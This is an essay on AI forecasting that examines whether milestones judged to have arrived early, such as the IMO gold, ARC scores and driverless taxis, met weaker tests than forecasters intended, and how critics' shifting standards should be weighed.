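# Whether AI milestones counted as early were narrower than forecasters meant

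## What a forecast milestone measures

An AI milestone is an event that a forecaster names in advance as a sign that AI has reached some ability. Examples include beating the best human players at Go, convincing judges in a typed conversation that the machine is a person, and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. Many newer milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters rely on such events because most of them care about AI that matches people in every area, and they have nothing to check until it exists. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on artificial general intelligence, so any record of their accuracy has to come from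 nearer-term questions that can be settled.

Several of these events came sooner than most forecasters expected, but people disagree about whether they showed the ability the forecasters had in mind or something narrower with the same name.

What the record of AI forecasting shows depends on whether the milestones counted as early were as broad as forecasters meant. AI has long had a reputation for arriving late, and some writers suspect a lateness bias, a general tendency for AI milestones to arrive after their forecast dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2015), in *How we're predicting AI–or failing to*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would be created and found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Recent evidence points the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress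 wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, with the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects) underestimating progress most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts deny that there is anything to explain.

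Much of that recent evidence consists of benchmark scores and solved problems. Forecasters seem to have been too cautious lately if these results count as what they meant. If the results are discounted as weaker, forecasts of AI abilities look uniformly too optimistic, in the sense of expecting things too soon. Some of the surprises don't depend on this choice. Revenue, for example, is forecast for its own sake, while most milestones stand for something else. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the figure was $100 billion by July.

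### From the ability to the verdict

*Best practices for question writing*, by the forecasting group Parallel Forecast, gives an example question that resolves "yes" if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercially available speech recognition is better than human speech recognition, meaning that it makes fewer transcription errors.

A question like this starts with an intended capability, the ability the forecaster had in mind, such as a machine following speech as well as a person does. Nobody can observe that directly, so the question writer picks an observable test to stand for it, here the error rate. That choice is the operationalization. The resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a judge will rule that the event has happened: a reputable journal, a product on sale, a lower error rate than the human one. The judge later compares events with the criteria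 and enters a verdict, which is the only part of this process that goes into the forecaster's track record.

Social scientists measure things they cannot see, such as ideology or democracy, and have long used a chain of steps to get from a concept to its measurements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt this scheme to AI in *Position*. It runs from a background concept (everything people might mean by "mathematical reasoning") to a systematized concept (one explicit definition), then to a measurement instrument and the measurements. The scheme separates conceptual objections, which concern the definition, from operational ones, which concern the instrument. For example, someone might object that following speech means grasping what the speaker wants, which is conceptual, or that the error rate came from clean studio recordings, which is operational. People can express either objection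 as "that isn't real speech recognition", but answering each takes different evidence.

A test may not measure the ability it is meant to, often because nobody defined that ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. If a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning, its ranking should resemble those of other reasoning benchmarks more than those of "knowledge" benchmarks. But among the capability benchmarks, rankings correlated about as strongly across labels as within them. One possible explanation is that models good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tentatively offers this explanation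 for the correlations among five benchmarks in a forecasting survey. Even if it is right, a high score is better evidence that a model is strong in general than evidence of which ability it has.

When the criteria fail to match the test, the usual reason is that they don't cover every outcome. Suppose the journal article finds that machines transcribe better in a few domains and worse in most others. The speech question's criteria don't cover that result, so whoever judges the question must make up a rule. Criteria can also count events that nobody had in mind. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about an incident causing loss of life in the South China Sea. The question was obviously aimed at military conflict, but a battleship running over a fishing boat could satisfy it.

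Whether AI reaches a milestone can depend on whether anyone bothers to make it do the task, as well as on whether it could. Parallel Forecast mentions a question on when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hand-coded knowledge. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so a sensible forecast depended mostly on whether a competent, well-funded team would take an interest, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty. A 2016 survey of AI researchers avoided this problem by asking when tasks would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. But a judge must then decide whether a lab could do a task, even if none has done it.

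Some milestones are never judged as met or missed. In September 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on a chatbot contest, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The median forecast from five forecasters was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" about a month after opening it. Similarly, the survey that Epoch AI analyzed included a forecast of whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion during 2025, but OpenAI dropped the category in April.

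### When an arrival counts as early

Milestone forecasts take two forms, and "early" means something different in each. In the first, forecasters predict when a fixed event will happen. Their median forecast is the group's middle answer, usually the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The milestone is early if the event comes before that year. In the second, forecasters predict the best AI score on a fixed date, and the milestone is early if the actual best score is above their median.

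The 2025 survey took the second form. Its 421 respondents, most of them fairly new to AI work and inclined to expect fast progress, gave a median forecast of 62% for the year's best result on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best result was 82%, which counts as early. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public code repositories, they expected 88% and the best result was 80.9%, which is late. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%, which is early by the definition, though the margin is too small to support an argument.

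A lead in benchmark points doesn't translate directly into a lead in years. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, passing the 2026 forecast a year early. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, within three points of the 2030 forecast and more than three years ahead of schedule.

A single early arrival is weak evidence of anything, because about half of a group's milestones should come early if its median dates are well judged. A long run of early arrivals would suggest that the group sets its dates too late, but the evidence would be weaker than if the milestones were independent, because one advance in AI can lead to a dozen of them at once.

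### Loose and strict readings

All of this assumes people agree on whether the event happened, but a milestone's wording can often be interpreted in more than one way. The loose reading is the least demanding interpretation the wording allows, and the strict reading is the most demanding.

In an invented case, a panel in 2018 gives 2030 as its median date for "AI can translate a novel as well as a professional". In 2024 a system translates a thriller, and readers who compare single pages can't tell its version from a professional's. In 2033 a system first translates a long literary novel well enough that a publisher prints it without corrections. A loose reading of the milestone puts it in 2024, six years before the panel's date, and a strict reading puts it in 2033, three years after. A scorer using the loose reading would count the forecast as evidence that experts underrate AI, while one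 using the strict reading would count the same forecast as evidence that they overrate it.

The event is early on one reading and late on the other only because the forecast, 2030, falls between the two arrival dates, 2024 and 2033. If the panel had forecast 2035, the event would have been early on both readings, by eleven years or by two, and scorers could disagree only about how early. Ambiguous wording therefore most distorts the scoring of forecasts that were roughly right.

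By 2026, the loose scorer can already record an error of six years. The strict scorer can't record one yet, because the publishable novel may still appear before 2030. Rejecting an early arrival therefore leaves the forecast undecided, not late. But if a scorer rejects every early arrival, the only decided forecasts will be those that came true on time and those whose dates passed without the milestone being met, so all the errors will be on the late side. The loose scorer's tally is biased the other way. Of the forecasts dated after 2026, only those met early can be settled by 2026, so including them exaggerates how early milestones arrive.

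The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that look just like an event he had predicted for the far future, but whose underlying achievement is not what everyone expected. His main example is the driverless taxi. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers go out to shut doors that customers have left open.

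Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that he had "meant really driverless" but would let the "watered down" kind qualify. Waymo was aiming for ten cities that year, and he expected the prediction to hold on either reading. The definition matters more for his prediction that a taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted part of one major city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. If Waymo counts, he was at least seven years too pessimistic, because it was running in five cities in 2025, but the prediction could still hold if the cars must operate with no humans standing by. Brooks knows better than anyone what he meant in 2018, but he is also judging his own predictions.

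### Tests harder than the ability

A milestone's wording can also exclude an AI that has the ability forecasters had in mind. The *IMO Grand Challenge*, proposed by researchers interested in computer-checked mathematics, was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under its draft rules, the AI would receive the problems in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and answer in the same language, with no partial credit. The AI's makers would also have to publish its code before the first day of the contest.

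In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was settling the terms of a forecast against the researcher Paul Christiano when he noticed the last condition, that the system be open source. In the exchange, reproduced in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could block a "yes" even if the technical capability existed. He restated his forecast as a probability above 16% that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another bet, which used the wording of a Metaculus question but also counted closed-source systems.

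In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the olympiad's president confirmed the gold. The system was proprietary and did not use Lean. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold resolved to "yes", with Christiano's agreement. In a thread titled *gdm claims gold medal* on the grand challenge's own discussion board (Thaman, 2025), nobody claimed that the system had met the challenge's conditions. One participant suggested relaxing them, arguing that they were only meant to make the result verifiable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand proof-checking software and open-source methods, requirements that Yudkowsky had seen as incidental to the ability.

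Even a milder condition can shift a date. In autumn 2025, after the gold had already been won, 28 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of July 2026 for a *publicly available* language model to do the same. They were forecasting when a company would release a model at least as much as they were forecasting mathematical skill.

### Three views of the early arrivals

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's version, in which people redefine "real intelligence" after each AI success and dismiss the skill involved as merely mechanical.

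AI milestones that arrive early often disappoint, and there are three views of how to judge them. One is that the machines did what the forecasters meant, and critics raised the standard afterwards. Another is that the tests were weaker than the abilities they stood for from the start. The third is that only the written criteria count, so what anyone had in mind should not affect the scoring.

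## The case that early arrivals met a weaker test

The suspicion that AI's successes are smaller than they sound is almost as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. By the early 1960s some writers thought both predictions were well on the way to coming true. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, examined the evidence. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for a proof he said the greatest mathematicians had failed to notice for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem, which states that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, was one of the first in Euclid, and that the proof dated back to Pappus, around AD 300. A chess program that Simon had helped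 to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

People who discount early arrivals today make much the same complaint, but about events that did satisfy the wording of a forecast.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought the mistake came from picturing intelligence as a continuum, with current programs at the low end and people further along, so that every success covers part of the distance. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his definition, in which "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". She also quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

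Machine translation shows how people come to make this mistake. Bar-Hillel reported in 1960 that researchers had solved a large number of problems early on, and that many of them expected a working system soon. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard, so the number of solved problems did not indicate how much work was left.

A forecaster who names a milestone usually places it on a scale of general ability. Playing chess at world-champion level looks far along that scale because the people who can do it are very clever. If a program reaches that level by a method that works only for chess, it has met the milestone, but AI may be no closer to the other abilities the forecaster expected to come with it.

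A claimed first step can still turn out to be a real one. Mitchell's examples of overclaiming include a magazine that reported the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and a description of the language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". The claim about GPT-3 has held up much better, since GPT-3 belongs to the line of language models that led to today's coding agents. Even at the time, the two systems were visibly different, because Deep Blue played only chess while GPT-3 could attempt many tasks that nobody had trained it for. The range of tasks a system could attempt was therefore a better guide to later progress than how impressive its achievement was.

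### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines skill as how well a system does a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Comparing the intelligence of two systems therefore requires accounting for their priors (the knowledge that developers built in), their experience (the data or practice they had) and how far the new tasks differ from what their priors and experience cover. By this definition, if two systems play a new game equally well, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

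Developers can therefore raise a program's skill without making it more intelligent, by writing in more knowledge or supplying more data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, the program uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else, and its makers would have learned nothing about how to build a more flexible system.

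On this account, forecasters go wrong by reasoning from people to machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and will probably learn other things well too. A chess program's skill may instead come from the general ability of its programmers. Chollet uses this to answer the charge of the AI effect, that critics lose interest in a task once a machine can do it. He argues that those critics were looking for the process that produces skills, and were shown only one of its products. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

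The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a similar warning in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, while denying that intelligence fits on a single scale. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. With so many possible goals and environments, and so many defensible ways to weight them, any overall score would be arbitrary. Human abilities come in a familiar pattern, so we may be able to infer something about a person's other abilities from an IQ score. AI is "strange intelligence", which can be superhuman at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it obvious that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence.

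How strange AI is remains an empirical question. Correlations among benchmark scores suggest that AI abilities may tend to occur together too, but they cover only the abilities that have benchmarks.

### Five ways a weaker version comes first

A milestone is met by the first event that satisfies its wording, which will tend to be the easiest one that does. That event can fall short of the intended capability for at least five reasons.

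Builders can make a specialised machine that does a task without the abilities people use for it, though forecasters tend to assume the machine will need them. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet comments that people do use these abilities in chess, but that a program can win without them. Later, OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. A human champion has only a few years of practice, and learning that fast is much of what makes the champion impressive.

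The selection of milestones can also be biased toward tasks that AI learns easily. A forecasting question needs a clear verdict, so question writers prefer tasks with definite rules and checkable answers. AI learns such tasks best because developers can score huge numbers of attempts automatically and train on the results. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a domain if the training data cover it well enough and its answers can be verified. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes this bias in her own milestones in a footnote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Go, for example, has fixed rules and a winner. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Mitchell cites, pointed out that charades would be far more challenging for AI, but a question about charades would need somebody to judge the acting. Each milestone may be exactly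 what its forecaster meant, but it is a mistake to treat a list chosen this way as a fair sample of what AI can do.

Once a test is named, developers can collect or generate similar problems and train on them, so that the score rises faster than the ability. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles published in 2019, to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is unique, and the organisers keep some of them private. Even so, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that now runs the benchmark, describes signs that AI models had trained on this kind of puzzle. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and in one test the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.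 ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation believes that frontier models had seen enough similar puzzles to need less reasoning on new ones, whether or not their developers intended it.

Lenient conditions can also make a milestone count as reached earlier. A phrase like "plays chess" doesn't specify how many attempts the machine gets, how much time and computing power it may use, or who judges the result. According to Dreyfus, a 1956 chess program from Los Alamos beat a weak player, but on a six-by-six board. Computing power is a more common issue now, including for olympiad results. Chollet and colleagues checked a system built around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025, from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The 54% would count toward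 a forecast of the best score, but a forecaster thinking of what a model can do at an ordinary price might have meant the 31%.

The last reason is a weak human baseline, the human score that a system's score is compared with. Mitchell describes three language benchmarks named for question answering, reading comprehension and general language understanding. By 2021 the best systems had passed the human scores on all three, and a headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The human scores typically came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for small payments. A careful reader with more time might well do better. Mitchell mainly objects that the benchmarks tested very limited versions of the abilities they were named for, and that systems could often use statistical patterns to find the right answer without having those abilities.

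Human baselines can also be too high. ARC-AGI-2's organisers describe its puzzles as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two testers solved each one. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so a typical person would presumably score below 100%.

### Whether any success can be called narrow

One objection is that this argument can be made after any success, because every test is limited and a critic can always name a wider ability that it didn't cover. Chollet's principle that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence would discount almost every milestone in advance. His own benchmark can be criticized in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target". A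 moving target is reasonable for finding out what AI still can't do, but it would be an unfair way to score old forecasts, which have to be judged against the target the forecaster set.

The objection that an early arrival met a weaker test counts against it only if a text written before the event shows that the forecasters meant something stronger. The text might be the forecast itself, the notes to a question, the rules of a challenge, or an essay in which the forecaster explains what the milestone would show. Later recollections are much poorer evidence, because by then everyone knows the outcome.

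Simon's theorem passes this test easily. His forecast contained the words "important" and "new", and a proof about isosceles triangles known since antiquity is neither. Newell's text on chess is weaker evidence. He wrote it 24 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and it shows which abilities he thought chess involved. But in the passage that Chollet quotes, Newell draws on studies of human players and doesn't say that a winning machine would need the same abilities. The demands that Dreyfus made in 1965 can show that he hasn't raised the standard since, but he was a critic, so they can't show what the forecasters meant.

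ARC is an unusually clear case because its designer, Chollet, wrote down the stronger meaning in 2019. He argued that if a program could solve ARC at human level, people would be able to program an AI with just a handful of demonstrations, for a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove wrong, as Newell's hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles could be solved by shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

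### What the view predicts

If an AI system reached a milestone early by passing a weaker test than forecasters meant, it should fail when the conditions change slightly, because a specialised method or narrow training depends on the original conditions. The wider ability should also arrive noticeably later. If the system still succeeds after such changes and the wider ability arrives at the same time, the test was good enough, even if it was loosely worded.

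OpenAI Five fits the prediction about small changes. According to Chollet, it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. After OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found strategies within days that reliably beat it. Researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs too.

The evidence from ARC is harder to interpret. AI systems now score near the maximum on the original puzzles, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that solves one puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks, which is the kind of small change that matters here. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, and the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. People could solve all the games,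 while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

The change was not small, so the drop isn't necessarily the collapse the view predicts, though it looks like one. The 2019 puzzles never tested the ability to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal, so failing at this doesn't show that success on the puzzles was hollow. The two figures also measure different things. *ARC-AGI-3* scores systems on how many moves they need compared with people, so a system that finishes a game can still get a low score if it takes many more moves.

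Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that one bizarre failure is as weak a guide to a system's general ability as one success. For example, tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't see, though critics often conclude from such mistakes that the classifier never understood anything. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence. To show that a test was weak, critics need to find failures that are common under ordinary variations the forecaster would have expected the system to handle.

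If the wider ability follows within a year or two, the early milestone was a useful warning even though the test was weak. Dreyfus made a stronger claim, that the early successes were not steps toward the wider ability at all. ARC partly supports him. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, years of larger language models and more training data did little to raise scores on the original puzzles, and models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on them in March 2026. Scores rose when developers had models reason at length before answering. The foundation regards that jump, in late 2024, as the arrival of a real ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and credits the same advance with the commercial success of coding agents by late 2025. That ability is less than Chollet had hoped for in 2019, but much wider than solving grid puzzles. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers to alchemists, who could never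 have turned lead into gold without a deeper science, and he thought the corresponding change in AI would require machines other than digital computers. The change that raised ARC scores came five years after ARC was published and used digital computers.

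## The case that critics raised the standard afterwards

A success can also disappoint because the people judging it have come to expect more. In the Scientific American article on shifting definitions of intelligence, a friend of the author imagines taking today's AI systems back to 1995. He thinks most people then would call them humanlike, or even superhuman. If he is right, today's systems do what earlier forecasters had in mind.

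Nobody can run that experiment, and it may make the machines look better than they are. People in 1995 would judge them on a first impression, without the years that people in the 2020s have had to find their faults.

### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing, who proposed the conversation test in 1950, expected something like the AI effect before any AI existed. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) cites a section of one of his reports, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", in which he wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. How intelligent a machine seems therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows about it. Turing wanted the judges in his test to have no expertise in machines, and the paper connects this with his expectation that experts would explain the intelligence away. He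 also knew that people can make the opposite mistake and imagine intelligence in a simple program, which is now called the ELIZA effect after a 1966 chatbot. So a critic who thinks less of a machine after examining it more closely might be explaining away real intelligence or correcting an earlier overestimate.

The best-known statement of the AI effect is a line by the computer scientist Larry Tesler from around 1970. Tesler writes in his *CV* that people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about how people see themselves, while the misquotation is about which achievements the field gets credit for. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to say that anything a machine or an animal can do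 is not intelligence. His mention of animals suggests that he wasn't mainly complaining about how computer scientists are treated. Hofstadter cited the line in a 1979 book as "Tesler's Theorem", and later changed his own mind about what chess requires.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, came closer to the misquotation. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with only the problems that nobody could solve yet. Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint more than 20 years ago, saying that whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, "it stops being magical; we say, 'Oh ..." (quoted in Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024, *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*).

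Brooks once complained that people stop calling something AI once they understand how it works. An optimist could turn that complaint against him, since he now doubts that taxis with remote staff are really driverless. But he has a good answer, which is that whether a taxi service needs people standing by is a question of fact. His doubt would be the same if nobody understood how the car's software worked.

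### Three changes that share a name

People use "AI effect" to describe at least three different changes, and only one of them, a change in how a milestone is defined, would mean that critics had raised the standard.

People may stop calling a technology AI. Packt's *Always one step ahead* gives the example of A* search, a method video games use to find paths, which was a new AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary search algorithm. People who no longer call it AI don't deny that it does exactly what it did before. Labels also change for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that during "AI winters", when funders had lost faith in the field, researchers kept working on problems such as speech processing and planning, often without calling the work AI. *AI as IA* (2025) describes the label's meaning as broadening since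 about 2010, because everyone now wants to be associated with AI.

People may also value a skill less once machines have it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) gives the example of arithmetic, which people admire less in one another now that calculators make it easy to get the right answer. The paper suggests that machines keep shifting our ideal of exceptional performance, much as students who all try to beat the average on an admissions test end up raising it. This may be why intelligence so often seems to be whatever machines can't do yet. But someone who finds perfect arithmetic dull can still agree that machines do it perfectly, and a forecast that they would do so would still be right.

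A change of definition is more serious. Suppose someone says in 1990 that beating the world chess champion would show general intelligence, then says in 1998 that general intelligence was always about holding a conversation. A machine that has beaten the champion has met the original standard, and the person's later disappointment is no evidence that it fell short. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) acknowledges that people seem to invent a harder test as soon as a machine passes the current one. It also offers the kinder explanation that they revise the tests because they are learning what intelligence is. To tell these two cases apart, we need to know why the person changed the definition.

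### What surveys have measured

The poll by Gustafson and colleagues is about the label. They published it in December 2024, but the survey firm XandY had questioned its 1,527 American adults a year earlier, from November 18 to 21, 2023. Respondents said which of several technologies they considered to be AI:

| Technology | Share calling it AI |
|---|---|
| Navigation apps | 31% |
| Translation tools | 38% |
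| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
| Humanoid robots that can converse | 58% |
| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Chatbots | 61% |

Gustafson and colleagues take this as an illustration of Tesler's saying that technologies stop being called AI once they become commonplace. But a single poll can't show that people stopped calling something AI, because many of these respondents may never have thought of a navigation app as AI. The result for robots also fits the explanation badly. Hardly anyone has a talking humanoid robot at home, so if familiarity removes the label, far more people should have called these robots AI than the assistants on their phones, but the shares were about equal. Respondents also weren't asked how well any of these technologies work or whether they are intelligent.

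The psychologists Santoro and Monin came closer to measuring a change of definition in *The AI Effect* (2023), though they asked about the definition of being human. They became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), Santoro noticed that people discussing such milestones seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do.

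The two researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic and language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, but by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the distinctive ones.

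In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Further experiments, which brought the total to nearly 5,000 participants, tested other explanations, such as people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The result held up, and just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

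Santoro and Monin had also expected people to rate the shared attributes as less essential, which would have been the classic AI effect, but those ratings did not fall. People who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as before. Adding requirements without dropping any can still raise a standard, since a machine that has logic now needs humour as well. But most of the attributes that gained importance, such as love, spirituality and relationships, have never been AI milestones, and someone could rate them all highly without thinking any less of a win at Go. The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and a language model might now seem to share some of the distinctive attributes.

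Neither the poll nor the experiments followed the same people over time, and neither asked anyone for a forecast. Without following the same people, a standard can appear to rise when nobody has changed their mind. Say that in 1990 five critics think chess requires general intelligence and five others think only conversation does. After a machine wins at chess, the first five either accept that it is intelligent or stop commenting. The critics who still object are the five who always required conversation. A journalist who treats "the critics" as one person will report that they raised their standard. To show that critics did so, we would need statements from the same person before and after the success.

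### When it is reasonable to trust a test less

Even if the same person did change their mind, the change may have been justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a certain machine has general intelligence, and is sure that a machine with general intelligence would win a certain match. How much a win should raise that probability depends on how often machines *without* general intelligence would win. Suppose they would win 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 machines like this one, 100 would have general intelligence and all of them would win. Of the other 900, 45 would win. A win should therefore raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to 100 out of 145, or 69%.

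Now suppose that researchers discover a way to win that requires no general ability, and that machines without general intelligence win 90% of the time as a result. Of those 900 machines, 810 win. The 910 winners include 100 with general intelligence, so the same win raises the probability that a machine has general intelligence only to 11%.

In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after a win = odds before × (chance of winning with general intelligence ÷ chance of winning without it)

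The forecaster starts at odds of 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is 20 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. The two cases differ only in the forecaster's estimate of how easily a machine could win without general intelligence. The forecaster means the same thing by "general intelligence" in both and demands no more of the machine in the second.

Bender writes that in 1950, a computer that could hold an open-ended conversation would have seemed very good evidence that it could think. In her account, the ELIZA program had made it apparent by 1966 that the conversation test called for simulating conversation, which a short list of rules could do to some extent. Someone who trusted the test in 1950 therefore had a reason to distrust it in 1966 that had nothing to do with protecting human pride.

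A surprising win is a reason to suspect the test, even if critics seem to be making excuses because people often discover a shortcut only when a machine takes it. Suppose the forecaster had put the chance that a shortcut existed at 20%, and the chance that a machine without general intelligence would win at 90% if it did and 5% if it didn't. Such a machine then had a 22% chance of winning. A win should raise the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 34%, and the probability that a shortcut exists from 20% to 61%, even before anyone has looked inside the machine.

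Bayes' rule also implies that if a loss would have counted against the machine, a win must count at least a little in its favour. Even in the second case the probability rises by a point. Giving a success no weight is therefore inconsistent if the critic has learned only that the machine succeeded, though it can be reasonable if the critic has also learned how the machine did it.

The fact the critic has learned must also be more typical of machines that lack the ability than of machines that have it. "It's just a computation" fails this requirement because it is true of every program, including any intelligent one. "It relies on a way of scoring chess positions that is useless for anything else" meets the requirement. Complaints about brute force fall in between. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* points out that the human brain is also a product of brute force, since evolution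 optimised it for the problems people face.

Critics who drop one test should be able to say what would convince them instead, before a machine has done it. Some definitions of thinking make this impossible. In *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck (1979) says that smart computers don't really think if one insists that thinking can happen only inside a human skull. A person who holds that definition hasn't raised the standard, but no milestone could convince them that a machine thinks.

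A revised standard, whether or not it is sound, applies to what the win shows about the machine and doesn't make the forecast date correct. A forecaster who expected the win in 2030 and saw it in 2020 was wrong by ten years, even if the win turned out to show very little.

### Sceptics who had put it in writing

In a public bet, unlike in the surveys, a sceptic writes down in advance what would count as reaching the milestone, and somebody with money at stake remembers it.

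In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that AI would not do much better on his exams by January 30, 2029. By then Caplan is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A on at least five, and he can appeal to another economist if the grading seems unfair.

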